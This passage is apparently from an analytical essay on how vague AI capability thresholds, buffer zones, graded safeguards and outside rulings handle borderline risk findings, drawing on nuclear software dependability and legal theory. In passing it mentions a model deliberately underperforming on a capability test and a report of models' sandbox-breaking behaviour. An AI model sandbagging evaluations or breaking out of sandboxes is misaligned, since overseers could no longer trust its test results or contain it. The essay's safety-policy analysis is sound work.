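|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million |
| 28%, as in the running example with independent premises | 281 in a million |

Better evidence might reduce the chance of error from 1% to 0.1%, or safeguards might reduce the chance that an error leads to harm, say from one in a thousand to one in 10,000. Either would bring the total down from 11 in a million to about 2 in a million. This is a good reason to add safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

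The calculation requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and often nobody has one. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work out what an engineer can claim without that estimate. They started from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler back-up system. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

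Some of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that if engineers were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Suppose an expert has a doubt of *x* about the claim that a system's chance of failure is below *y*. In the worst case, the chance of failure is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and failure is certain if the claim is false. The expert's probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

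y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This bound can never be smaller than the doubt, *x*. With a 1% doubt that the risk is at most one in a million, the bound is just over 1 in 100, roughly 900 times the 11 in a million above. To treat the risk as certainly no higher than one in 1,000, an engineer would need 99.91% confidence that it is no higher than one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that the bound is too pessimistic to be very useful in practice by itself.

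Successful operation lowers the bound quickly. If an expert is 99% confident that the chance of failure is below 0.0005, the bound starts at 0.0105. It drops to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure, because a system that fails often would probably have failed by then. The bound never drops below 0.0005, however long the record, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being free of faults.

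An AI developer would struggle to build such a record. The method assumes that the demands used in testing resemble those in real use and that someone notices every failure. People who misuse a model adapt to its safeguards and hide what they are doing, so a first month with no detected failures is little evidence that the safeguards will hold in the next.

### Four responses to a borderline finding

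A regulator or developer can *draw a bright line* before testing starts, such as a factor of exactly 2. The borderline zone has no clear edge, so someone who wants the line at the safe end has no better reason to choose 1.5 than 1.4. Once the line is drawn, this vagueness no longer affects how evaluators apply the rule. Measurement error can still make it unclear whether a model has crossed the line, as when METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for Anthropic's research threshold of 2. Even a bright line therefore needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

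A *buffer zone* requires safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. The phrase "sufficiently far below" in Anthropic's old policy created one. Its outer edge was vague, but a mistake there is less serious than a mistake at the threshold, because the worst result is an unnecessary safeguard on a harmless model. However, the buffer could keep growing, because if reviewers extend it to every model that might be inside it, they then have to consider the models that might be inside the extended buffer. They can stop this only by setting the outer edge at a specific number, even an arbitrary one.

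A buffer also protects only against errors smaller than itself. Setting the limit at half the dangerous level helps if a test is slightly inaccurate, but not if the model deliberately underperformed on it. Bishop and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, since claiming less than the evidence suggests does not remove the doubt *x*.

*Graded safeguards* replace one large step with several small ones. In the running example, a developer might add monitoring at a factor of 1.2, filters at 1.5 and vetting of users at 3. It is still unclear exactly where each step begins, but a misjudgement matters less because models just below and just above a step get almost the same safeguards. Anthropic says that once it has suitable safeguards in place, the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes "less load-bearing".

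That is true, but safety then depends on the safeguards. Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, which would bypass the filters. A developer may also loosen its safeguards gradually. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust and that it has been trying to reduce false alarms. An outsider could check this only by seeing which requests now get through. Some decisions, such as whether to publish a model's files for anyone to download, can't be made by degrees.

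The remaining option is an *outside ruling*, in which an independent body can settle the case with authority and without a financial interest in the answer. The threshold's vagueness is a problem here if the developer decides which cases are doubtful enough to refer, because the developer can call a borderline case clear and keep the decision for itself. A rule that sends every model above a low test score to the outside body would prevent this.

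At present, outsiders mostly advise on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic made the ruling. A government can still overrule a developer. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after the date on their system card. It is unclear whether the directive was related to the CB-2 ruling, so the episode is weak evidence of how an outside ruling on a threshold would work.

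### Are vague rules better than precise ones?

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a *standard*. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, but leave courts to decide afterwards what a standard required. Working out a rule in advance takes effort, which is more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

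On this reasoning, AI thresholds are better written as standards, because few models come near them and each new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its predefined tests. But a court can usually decide after an accident whether someone drove too fast, whereas a decision about a catastrophic weapon has to be made before the harm, when nobody knows how a later judge would read the standard.

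Vague rules can also discourage developers from stopping just short of a limit. If the limit is a factor of 2, a company can aim for 1.9, or adjust the one ability that the test measures. If the limit is "substantial uplift" and a regulator will interpret it, a careful company stays well below it because it can't tell where the regulator will draw the line. This works only if someone other than the developer interprets the threshold. A developer that interprets its own vague threshold has no such reason for caution, since it can decide that every borderline model is on the safe side.

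Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, doubts that vagueness is useful in itself. He examines nine arguments for its value in everyday conversation and finds none conclusive. In one, Ann asks Bob to fetch a blue book from the library. They disagree slightly about which books count as blue, but Bob still finds it faster than by searching at random. Lanius replies that the vagueness of "blue" did no harm but didn't help either, since Bob would have done better if they had agreed exactly. He finds a tenth argument more promising, but it treats the function of vagueness as purely strategic. That is little reassurance in a safety policy, where the developer may be the one using vagueness strategically.

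Lanius also distinguishes vagueness from *generality*, a word's ability to cover many different things. Much of the flexibility credited to vague thresholds comes from generality. For example, "doubles a novice's chance of completing any step in making a weapon" is general enough to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but its cut-off is exact. A developer who defends "significantly" as flexible should therefore explain why a general but precise phrase wouldn't be flexible enough. Lanius's conclusion doesn't show that vague legal standards are never worthwhile, because he leaves the law to a separate debate.

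The case against vague rules is strongest when the company that profits from a release also interprets the rule. Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 may all be correct, and it published a good deal of evidence against its own conclusion. But no outsider can say what evidence would have forced it to decide differently.

A policy can use a number to trigger a review and a vague standard to decide the outcome. In the running example, a factor of 1.5 could trigger an outside review. The reviewers would then ask whether the uplift was "substantial", given the regulator's limit on harm, and the safeguards would stay in place if they couldn't decide. A developer could still aim for 1.49, but would gain little because that is below every admissible cut-off. Measurement is a harder problem, because detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 successes per 100 would take about 1,600 novices in each group. In practice,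 the trigger would therefore have to be a test score, and the policy would again depend on a premise like premise 3, linking scores to what people can do.
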